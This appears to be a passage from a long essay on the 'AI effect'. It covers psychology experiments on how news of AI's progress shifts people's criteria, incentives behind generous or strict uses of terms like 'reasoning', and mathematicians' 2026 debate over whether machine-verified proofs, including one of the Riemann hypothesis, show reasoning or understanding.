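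In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If benchmark scores measured everything that matters for this work, two models with nearly the same scores should not have differed so much.

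Other tests of work show similar gaps. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of paid freelance projects, the top score was 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*), up from 2.5% the previous October, so this gap is closing quickly.

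FrontierMath can still be a good test of mathematics, but this counts against using it to infer how well a model reasons in general. People make that inference easily because human mathematicians tend to reason well about other things too. Hong and colleagues suggest that machines may differ because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that took judgement. Independent evidence of this kind justifies asking for a different test, because it comes from what the models did and not from an assumption about what they are.

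The Epoch study has its own bias. Before publishing the October results, the researchers removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt and Epoch had partly automated that step. They disclosed this, and removing the task makes sense for a company that wants to know what its staff still have to do. But if researchers remove each task as soon as a machine can do it, the remaining tasks will always make machines look incapable. Keeping the removed tasks in the total would avoid this.

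## Motives and interests that shift the standard

Dropping a task as soon as a machine can do it looks suspicious even when, as at Epoch, the researchers have a sensible reason. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes two ways to read such changes. People may be redefining intelligence to keep machines out, or they may have come to understand intelligence better. Both readings predict a new test after each success, so the sequence of tests can't show which is right. Psychologists have looked more directly for a motive to exclude machines by telling one group of people about AI's successes and another about something else, then comparing what the groups say.

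Most of these experiments start from social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and want those groups to stay distinct from others. When a rival group catches up on one trait, people can decide that a different trait matters more, which psychologists call social creativity. A school that keeps losing to its neighbour at football might take more pride in its orchestra. In the experiments on AI, machines are the rival group to humans.

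### What people value after reading about AI

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin began their research at Stanford when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people often responded to such news by talking about what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that Monin also kept hearing that each advance was "not real intelligence" but only mimicry and pattern matching.

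Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 participants in all. They listed 20 human attributes, ten of which they thought AI shared, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and doing computations. They thought the other ten, such as having a personality, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love, were distinctive to humans. In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. They rated humans higher on all 20, even doing computations, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

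About 800 people took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Later studies tested whether the effect came instead from thinking of any nonhuman thing as humanlike, or from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, a brief mention of AI's advances was enough to produce the effect.

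Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people who read about AI would rate the shared attributes lower, but those readers didn't. This limits what we can conclude about reasoning from the studies, because using logic is the listed attribute closest to reasoning. If people demoted whatever machines could do, they should have rated logic lower. At most, logic became less important relative to love or morality.

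The question was also about being human, not intelligence. Someone can believe that love is essential to being human and still think a machine has reasoned when it proves a theorem. Ratings of what is essential to being human therefore don't measure people's judgements about whether a machine's advance is "not real intelligence".

Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they ask whether people who use these models every day still feel threatened by news of AI's progress. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication that would answer this.

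However, an earlier paper, *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern. An AI program's defeat of a human Go champion made rationality seem less secure as a human distinction. In further studies, people prompted to compare humans with machines tended to rate traits such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human, or as stronger in people than in machines. As in the Stanford studies, people put more weight on feeling rather than concluding that the winning program wasn't rational.

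### Ratings of thought and reasoning

No published experiment seems to have asked people what a system must do to count as reasoning, told them that a machine had done it, and then asked again. Two recent projects come closer than the Stanford studies do.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, ran three experiments with 920 people in China. They studied agency, the capacity to think and act, which they measured with seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third read nothing. The preregistered second experiment compared only the first two texts. In the third, everyone read about robots' progress. Half then read that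 the robots' behaviour was enough to show agency like ours, and half read that it wasn't, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different.

| Experiment | People | What the two groups read | Average rating of agency | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | Robots have high agency / low agency | 4.65 / 5.20 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 350 | Robots have high agency / low agency | 4.85 / 5.27 | 0.48 |
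| 3 | 330 | Robots' agency is like ours / is not | 4.63 / 4.84 | 0.23 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the first experiment, the group that read nothing averaged 5.01, close to the group that read about primitive robots. The second and third experiments also measured ratings of emotional abilities, which hardly changed.

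Here people do seem to demote thinking once machines can do it, as Santoro and Monin had expected, but the ratings have another possible explanation. Participants rated whether each ability was "more essential for humans versus robots", on a scale from 1 for robots to 7 for humans. Someone who has just learned that robots can plan might reasonably decide that planning is more essential to robots than they had thought, and no less essential to people. That would lower their rating, just as a lower opinion of planning would. Every average stayed above 4, the midpoint, so people still tended to associate these abilities more with humans.

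Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in agency ratings to a threat to human distinctiveness. They measured this threat by asking people how much they agreed that, for example, robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. Reading about capable robots raised agreement by a full point on a seven-point scale, but in their statistical model this increase accounted for only about a fifth of the fall. People can also agree that the boundary is blurred without feeling threatened. The third experiment was meant to vary the threat itself, but its two texts also took opposite positions on whether robots really have agency, so some participants may simply have found one of the arguments convincing.

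Xu and colleagues think earlier studies missed the effect because they used abilities people have long shared with machines, such as computing and detecting sounds. That doesn't explain Santoro and Monin's result for logic very well. The difference in the questions may matter more, since Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute was to being human, without asking for a comparison with robots.

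In a pilot study for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett (2026) had 374 people in Britain read about an imaginary system called OmegaAI. Half read that it had proposed a promising vaccine, much like one that scientists were secretly testing. The others read that its proposals made almost no biological sense. Participants rated how far it could "reason, problem solve, and acquire new knowledge", from 1 to 7. The successful version averaged 5.42 and the unsuccessful one 3.60, an effect size of 1.22. In another pilot, 331 people read either optimistic or pessimistic expert forecasts about AI in general, and the effect size was 1.47.

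These effects are more than twice as large as the falls in the ratings of agency that Xu and colleagues found, and they go against the AI effect, because people who heard that a machine had succeeded were much more willing to say that it could reason. The texts made this answer easy, though, by stating that OmegaAI's answers suggested either a clear understanding of the disease or no actual understanding. Participants also didn't explain their judgments, so their criteria may or may not have changed. The results still count against the idea that people automatically deny reasoning to any machine that succeeds.

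### Changing criteria for art

The clearest experimental evidence that people change a criterion comes from art. The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* examined discussions in Reddit's art forums and reviews on Artnet from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, writers gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI than to criteria that do. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT was a text program, several popular image generators had come out earlier that year, and other things in the art world may have changed in the same months.

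A preregistered experiment in the same preprint avoids this problem. Some participants judged an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others judged only human-made sculptures. When rating the human's work, those who had seen the AI's sculpture put more weight on criteria that apply less to AI. They evidently applied the new criteria to people too, which a critic who only wanted an excuse to reject machines would have no reason to do.

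A wish to protect human distinctiveness could explain this shift, but so could having machine work to compare with human work. When every work in a gallery is by a person, viewers have no reason to ask whether a person made it or what the artist had lived through. Once some works are by machines, the answers distinguish one work from another. Similarly, people who move to a city where food prices vary start to mention price, though they haven't changed their minds about whether it matters.

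In four experiments with 1,708 participants, published in 2023, Kobe Millet and colleagues showed people the same artwork with different labels. People liked it less when it was labelled as made by AI. They also found it less creative and felt less awe, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues see this as a defence of a worldview in which humans are special. But anyone who already believes that machines can't be creative will call a machine's picture uncreative, whether or not the belief comforts them.

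*Beyond ethics and aesthetics* explains low opinions of AI art without appealing to human uniqueness. People use the effort they think went into a work as a guide to its quality, and they often feel that an artist's touch leaves something of the artist in the object. If viewers think of AI as a tool, like a brush or a camera, they can still credit the person who used it. On this account, people may never have changed their standard, because effort and authorship were part of it before AI existed, when people paid less for a forged Vermeer than for a real one.

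Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands on how people view a task rather than a finished work. Participants first rated how meaningful it was to help write a slogan encouraging people to drink water, giving it an average of about 5 out of 7. The researchers then showed everyone three slogans, telling half of them that a marketing professional had written them and the other half that AI had. Those who thought AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful and put less effort into it. That fits the AI effect, but people might also see less point in writing a slogan because a free one is already available.

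### Crediting machines with too much

Under other conditions, people readily attribute human qualities to machines. The ELIZA effect is the best-known example. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews surveys that suggest something similar about current language models. In one, most American participants attributed at least some conscious experience to the models, and people more familiar with the systems attributed more. This seems to count against Brooks's theory that a machine stops seeming magical once people understand it, although someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works. Other research found that models seem more conscious to people when they use phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone or stories about themselves.

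Chiarella and colleagues contrast this with people's reluctance to attribute consciousness to fish and octopuses, despite behavioural evidence of pain in these animals. They suggest that people readily infer experience when they find language and apparent reflection, and discount other evidence when they don't. If so, people still treat language and reasoning as signs of a mind now that machines display them, and in one respect may even rely on them too much.

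Whether people attribute too much to machines depends on the facts about the machines. Chiarella and colleagues say they aren't trying to settle which systems are conscious, but in calling the survey results over-attribution, they assume that language models probably aren't. In addition, the surveys are about consciousness, and someone could think without contradiction that a machine reasons but feels nothing.

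Myers and Everett also found that participants rated the successful OmegaAI higher for morality as well as intelligence, 3.65 against 2.72 out of 7, although nothing in the text was about its morals. People impressed by one of a machine's abilities may credit it with others they have no evidence for.

Humanlike machines can also lower people's view of one another. Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people attributed a more humanlike mind to machines that showed social and emotional abilities. People's judgement of real humans then moved towards their lower judgement of the machines. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes one study in which participants who had seen robots behave emotionally, for example by dancing, were more likely to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing them in capsule dormitories.

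People in this case let the boundary between humans and machines blur and saw other people as less human, although social identity theory predicts that they would defend the boundary. When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, the result reversed, and people saw others as more human. Kim and McGill also found that a machine with high cognitive ability alone seemed to have less of a mind and lowered people's view of employees less. Reports of chess or mathematics programs may therefore lead people to stress the difference between humans and machines, while a friendly chatbot may lead them to overlook it.

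Chiarella and colleagues also cite evidence that people form such judgements on the spot, and that the wording and timing of a question affect them. That matters for the charge of moving the goalposts, because someone with no settled criterion before a machine succeeded can't have changed it afterwards.

### Changes that need no motive

People may also stop associating a task with intelligence because they no longer do it themselves. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), a philosophical paper, argues that once a computer takes over a task, what counts as human intelligence narrows. Someone with a calculator has to choose the right calculation and enter the numbers correctly, but doesn't have to multiply. Schools and employers then have good reason to test those remaining skills. This explains why people stop admiring quick mental arithmetic in one another, but it doesn't establish whether the calculator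 should count as intelligent.

People also misjudge how hard tasks are for machines. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed this among several fallacies about AI. Chess is hard for us and seeing a chair is easy, so people expected the same to be true for machines. The opposite turned out to be true, and people had to revise their ideas about what each task requires. This surprise could have changed their opinion of chess even if they had no wish to belittle the computer.

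Successful techniques also lose the AI label when other fields adopt them, as in the well-documented case of symbolic mathematics. The researchers who built AI systems sometimes encouraged such changes, partly to protect their careers. In 2005 John Markoff reported in the New York Times that when the field's reputation was at its lowest, some computer scientists and engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because they were afraid of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

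The public may withdraw the label as a technology becomes ordinary, but this is less certain. *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) reports a poll in which American adults were reluctant to classify familiar tools such as navigation apps as AI. The paper presents this as an example of the AI effect. But a single poll can't show that the same people would have called a navigation app AI when it was new, and many may never have thought about it.

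### Who gains from generous and strict words

There is good evidence that the label "AI" helps developers raise money, or is at least associated with raising more. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, examined 2,830 European startups that others had classified as AI companies. It found no evidence that AI mattered to the business in about 40% of them. It also found that startups in the AI category raised 15 to 50% more in a funding round than other technology companies. In March 2024 two investment firms agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had themselves made false claims about using AI.

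There is no comparable evidence about what a company gains by calling its product a reasoning model. Customers may pay more because of the word, and companies may even choose it for that reason. Both claims are plausible but conjectural, and the second, stronger one is part of the accusation of strategic polysemy. Mitchell points out that researchers with no commercial interest can mislead themselves in the same way. They say that a program "reads" a text because the word is convenient, then start to believe that the program does something close to human reading.

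Chatbot makers also build in emotional cues. *AI induced dehumanization*, by Kim and McGill, describes an industry trend towards emotionally intelligent agents, such as the companion app Replika and the mental-health chatbot Woebot. Their experiments suggest that such abilities lead people to attribute a mind to a machine. Companies probably gain if users feel understood and come back, but this doesn't show that they want anyone to believe the program reasons.

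Developers don't always benefit from making generous claims about their systems. When a Google engineer announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, Google rejected the claim. A company whose product might have feelings could face awkward questions about how it treats that product. The old agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so OpenAI stood to gain from a generous interpretation of the term and Microsoft from a strict one.

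Workers have a clearer interest in stressing what machines lack. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by the psychologist Adam Waytz in which science and engineering students who read about AI taking jobs were more likely to highlight creative abilities on their résumés. Professional graphic designers reacted similarly. This resembles social creativity, but the explanation may be less psychological, since job applicants have good reason to advertise skills that employers can't get from software.

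Professions sometimes write such an interest into a rule. Under the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, AI is not a writer and text it produces doesn't count as literary material. This stops studios from using AI drafts to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The writers were open about that purpose, and the rule doesn't depend on how well a machine can write. It would be an example of moving the goalposts only if someone cited it as evidence that machines can't write.

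Opinions about which skills take intelligence may also depend on who has those skills. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites historians who found that women and minorities were encouraged to get ahead by learning to code in the 1960s and 1970s, and that coding skills then lost status. If that is right, a skill can lose prestige when people with low social status master it, and mastery by machines may be the latest example. The essay also accuses AI's admirers of shrinking the definition of intelligence until it leaves out many human capabilities.

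Critics of AI have interests too. They have books to sell, and some have reputations that depend on earlier predictions. The claim that these interests have made any particular critic adopt a stricter standard is conjecture, as are most similar claims about AI's promoters. Hofstadter acknowledged an emotional stake in human superiority, but by 2023 he had given up the conclusion he wanted to keep.

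### Why a motive does not refute an argument

When Apple's researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, some commentators suggested that Apple was belittling a technology because it had fallen behind in it. One could be just as suspicious of Lawsen's reply, because Lawsen credited most of the writing to a Claude model and another Claude model was among those that had failed. Neither suspicion helps us decide who was right. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and anyone can check this, whatever the motives of the person who pointed it out.

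In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis coined the term Bulverism for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining why he holds his view instead of refuting it. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his mother dismiss his father's claim about triangles by saying he makes it only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute an argument again. Both sides of the dispute over machine reasoning can make this mistake. Enthusiasts can accuse sceptics of protecting their pride, and sceptics can accuse enthusiasts of protecting their investments, without examining what a model did.

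Motives matter more when somebody asks to be taken at their word. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a company would announce that its new model reasons if the model does, and a 90% chance that it would announce this if the model doesn't. Someone who thought before the announcement that the model was equally likely to reason or not should now put the probability that it does at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The company's interest makes its announcement almost worthless as evidence, but that interest isn't a reason to believe that the model doesn't reason. If the company also publishes the model's proofs, readers can check the proofs and ignore the announcement.

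An interested party can also mislead people with true statements, by publishing only the tests a model passed or only those it failed. A motive is therefore a good reason to ask what evidence is missing, such as how many problems the model attempted.

The experiments are a poor basis for accusing anyone in particular, because they measure averages. Even with the largest fall in agency ratings that Xu and colleagues found (*d* = 0.59), a randomly chosen person who had read about capable robots would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The participants were also ordinary people answering a short questionnaire, who had not spent years defending a definition. Mathematicians who have signed declarations about AI in their field do have a profession to protect, but whether they have an independent reason for their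 standard depends on what they argue.

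## Understanding as a further requirement: the dispute over AI proofs in mathematics

Mathematics is the hardest current test of the charge that critics keep moving the goalposts. Anyone with the right program can check a proof, whatever they think of the machine that wrote it, and many mathematicians had put their expectations in writing. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI systems went from solving school competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Over the same months, more and more mathematicians replied that solving problems had only ever been a means to understanding. To support the charge against them, a critic would have to show that they began saying this only once machines could solve the problems.

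### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The mathematician Emily Riehl was not worried. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, she pointed out that such models often write several solutions and submit the one they grade highest, which no student can do, and that a research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours. But she granted that the models' reasoning was "improving rather dramatically", and said she would be happy for an AI to solve her problems, "but only if the results are formally verifiable".

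Formal verification relies on a program called a proof assistant, of which Lean is the most popular. The writer states the theorem and every step of the proof in a computer language, and the program accepts a step only if a rule of logic allows it. A reader who trusts the program then only has to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

Research results followed within a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The answer disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars, and in October it released hundreds more results.

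On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained it the same day in a post with the mocking title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). If each whole number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln(*x*), we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted, which for a million is 1,000.

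The proof filled 17.4 million lines of Lean. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. The proof solved a research problem of the kind Riehl had contrasted with olympiad questions, and it came in the form she had asked for. But her condition was for trusting a machine's proof, and she had already been willing to say that the models reasoned.

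Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also predicted in 2022 that in 2029 AI would still be unable to convert arbitrary proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a program could check. McBurnett reports that in November 2026 about ninety people and their coding agents did this for a 940-page manuscript. This is evidence against the prediction but does not quite refute it, because people took part and one manuscript does not show that AI can convert arbitrary proofs. Marcus had offered the task as one of five tests of artificial general intelligence, so he could accept that AI can do it and still deny that AI reasons.

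In an interview published in December 2025, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Nine months later he signed a declaration that begins by accepting that language models can solve major open problems. He had changed his opinion of the machines, as the evidence required, but he had never said what a machine would have to do to count as reasoning.

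### The reply that solving problems is only a proxy

The first collective reply, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, came in June 2026. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others had met in Leiden the previous September, well before the unit-distance result, and a smaller group spent eight months writing the declaration. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports a great deal of argument along the way. The group wrote that a proof gives both the highest degree of certainty and an understanding of why its conclusion is true. It also objected to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure a product's general reasoning. Epoch AI's tests on its own office work support this complaint about construct validity, since models that had nearly saturated FrontierMath did badly on them.

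Michael Harris, a member of the group, put the point more strongly that month. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) called expanding human understanding the "primary goal" of mathematics, whereas the declaration he had helped write allowed for many reasons to do research, including curiosity and practical use.

The best-known reply is *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which 25 winners of the Fields Medal published on September 11. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it came a week after the Navier–Stokes result. The medalists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign" of new ideas, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying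 the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medalists fear that a stream of machine-made answers will end this process.

The medallists never deny in the declaration that AI systems reason. They accept that the systems solve major problems and even write of "AI-conceived ideas". Anyone who cites them as an example of the AI effect is mistaking a claim about the purpose of mathematics for one about machines.

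In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further and question whether the Riemann proof should count as a proof. They argue that proofs have to be intelligible and shareable to serve their purpose. In principle, a mathematician can check a proof without taking anybody's word for it. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem also had to understand the ideas that made it true. A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without making those ideas understandable.

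### Who asked for understanding before machines could prove theorems

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston measured mathematicians' success by whether their work helped people to think more clearly about mathematics, not by a "production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". One proof he had in mind dated from the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check 1,834 cases and showed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

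Thurston's view was not the consensus, and he had a stake in the dispute because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example when they criticised speculative mathematics. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), people who quote him often forget this context. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about assuming that the informal methods that suited him would work for others. Thurston's essay therefore shows that the demand for understanding is old, but not that mathematicians as a whole agreed with it.

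De Toffoli's requirement also predates the AI results. *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli 2021), which appeared online in December 2020, defines a proof as a correct deductive argument, from accepted premises, that is shareable. The website that published her later essay with Duede still introduced that essay as offering a "radical new definition" of proof. An argument is shareable if people with the right training could grasp it, and see why it seems correct, from some presentation of it. De Toffoli pointed out that a formal derivation might be too long for any group of people to grasp, in which case it would not be a proof in her sense. She also imagined extraterrestrials who find Fermat's Last Theorem an easy step from the axioms. Many of their results might not be shareable with us.

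She has not moved the goalposts, but her definition may not exclude the Riemann proof. It requires only that trained people *could* grasp the argument, and it lets them divide the work. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is too long for one person to check, qualifies because a community has grasped the parts. Someone who read a line of the Riemann proof every five seconds, for eight hours a day, would need more than eight years to finish, but a hundred people could do it in a month. Grasping the proof is much harder than reading it, so whether the argument is shareable depends on how well mathematicians can digest it, which nobody could have known in the first weeks.

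Duede's earlier work is harder to reconcile with the new essay. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) asked whether we can know a theorem by pure reasoning when a machine has done the work. They compared a computer to memory. A mathematician who recalls having proved a lemma is relying on that earlier reasoning, not running an experiment on her own brain. Similarly, a program that checks maps as Appel and Haken would have is doing their reasoning for them. A neural network isn't doing anyone's reasoning for them in this way, because nobody knows what method it follows. But if the network writes out a formal proof, and a program that people understand checks each step, then people can know the theorem, even if the proof is too long for any human to check.

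That description, written two years earlier, fits the Riemann proof almost exactly. In 2024 Duede was willing to call such a thing a proof and to say it gives genuine mathematical knowledge. In the later essay, he and De Toffoli write that proofs have needed to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. The two positions are compatible if the later one is about what mathematicians should want from a proof, but not if it means that a checked proof nobody can follow fails to justify the theorem. De Toffoli had published the stricter definition before that essay, but Duede had not.

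Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, refused to sign the September declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) wrote that he had set out his view a quarter of a century earlier in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, which distinguishes mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament. The declaration presented understanding as the purpose of the whole field and problem-solving as only a proxy for it, which was one side of an old disagreement.

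| Who | When | Requirement | What computers had proved by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurston | 1994 | Mathematics succeeds when people understand more | The four-colour theorem, by a method people wrote |
| De Toffoli | December 2020 | Trained people could grasp the argument | No major theorem with a language model |
| Riehl | August 2025 | A program can check the proof | Olympiad problems |
| Leiden group | June 2026 | Proofs bring certainty and understanding | The unit-distance result |
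| 25 Fields medallists | September 2026 | Understanding is the primary goal | The Navier–Stokes result |
| De Toffoli and Duede | After November 20, 2026 | Proofs are intelligible and shareable | The Riemann hypothesis |

The idea clearly did not come from a wish to discount AI, but many of the thousands who signed the medallists' declaration may have started to care about it only in 2026. Published statements can't rule that out.

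### What the profession rewarded

Some mathematicians accept that understanding is the goal but complain that their profession has never acted as if it were. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, makes this point in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Departments count papers and journals compete for results, so Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for producing output efficiently after decades of rewarding it. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, denies that the profession has nurtured its students and ideas with the care the medallists claim. He also notes that they released their declaration, which criticises companies for rushing out announcements, without allowing time for wider consultation.

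These complaints show that mathematicians rewarded theorems, but not that they believed theorems were the goal. A university can select students by exam marks while caring mainly about their ability to learn, as long as the two go together. Until recently, proving a hard theorem nearly always went together with understanding something new, but a machine can now supply the theorem without the understanding. That is an independent reason to stop measuring understanding by theorems, much as the discovery of a shortcut was a reason to stop measuring common sense by Winograd schemas.

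Accepted practice is a greater difficulty for anyone who says that proofs have *always* had to be intelligible. De Toffoli's own 2021 paper describes the case of Thomas Hales, who used a computer in 1998 to prove that the greengrocer's pyramid is the densest way to stack equal spheres. The twelve referees who worked on the proof said they were 99% sure of it, and a leading journal published it in 2005. The rest of the mathematical community accepted it without reservation only in 2017, after a team had formalised every step. A machine check removed the last doubts, without anyone having to understand the proof any better. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) likewise argues that earlier technology had moved the standard of proof in mathematics closer to that of the natural sciences, which accept well-run experiments as well as theory.

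Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, infers from such history that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his contribution to Proofs and Prompts, he argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. He compares losing old problems to losing the skill of finding longitude, which nobody mourns now that satellites do it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because sailors only wanted to know their position, while mathematicians may want to know why primes behave as they do, and a certificate that the hypothesis is true doesn't explain that.

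### Tao's list of goals

Terence Tao, who signed the medallists' declaration, had given the most careful version of their argument two months earlier, in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In the lecture, which he published in August as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he asked the audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical research, and then asked what mathematicians wanted from research.

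Tao began with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Taken literally, that goal rewards wrong solutions, which amateurs have long sent to mathematicians with public email addresses. So he added that someone must verify the solutions. Because a verified proof might still be one that nobody understands, he also required the authors to communicate it clearly. Even a clear proof is of little use until other mathematicians have digested and accepted it. Finally, the result has to enter the textbooks in its most natural form, with what Tao calls its "right proof rather than its first proof".

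This looks like a clear case of moving the goalposts, with a new condition added each time a machine might meet the last. Tao's explanation is that the goals used to advance together, so mathematicians had to name only one to get the others. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI companies have strong reasons to make solving problems the target, because a solved problem makes a good headline. His account also implies that proofs will pile up faster than people can check, explain and absorb them.

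Tao had warned that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain, and said that such a proof "should be viewed as incomplete". He published this three months before the Riemann proof appeared, so he could not have invented the condition in response to it, although he did write after the unit-distance result.

He applies the condition to people as well. He thinks authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, whether or not they used AI. But the later stages on his list depend on acceptance by human mathematicians, and he doesn't believe human referees can be removed from the process. No machine could complete those stages alone, however well it reasoned, so the list is useless as a test of what a machine can do, though it is a reasonable description of what a profession wants.

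Tao also argues that an explanation can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. As a young man he struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers and learned from them how Bourgain thought. His argument is plausible, but here he comes closest to an objection that no machine could satisfy, since he criticises AI for writing badly and also warns that it may write too well. He would need to show that readers learn less from smoother text, which somebody could test.

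### Whether the system reasoned

People who argue about the Riemann proof often conflate three questions that depend on different evidence: whether the system reasoned, whether it understood what it proved, and whether people learned anything from the proof.

In the logical sense of reasoning, the proof is about as strong a case as there could be, because Lean has confirmed that every step follows. Lean checks only the finished proof, not how the system found it, but a system can't find such a proof by luck. With only ten plausible choices at each line, even a proof of a hundred lines would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions.

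The system also solved a problem that had no earlier proof to copy, but Alpöge worked on it too. McBurnett quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more earlier. The result is therefore excellent evidence that Claude can carry out a very long argument, but it shows less clearly who had the decisive ideas.

A smaller experiment, First Proof, gives clearer evidence on this point. As Tao describes it, mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never posted online, and four AI systems attempted them under controlled conditions in 2026. Expert referees accepted at least one solution to seven of the ten. Neither recall nor help from a mathematician who already knew where to look can easily explain that result.

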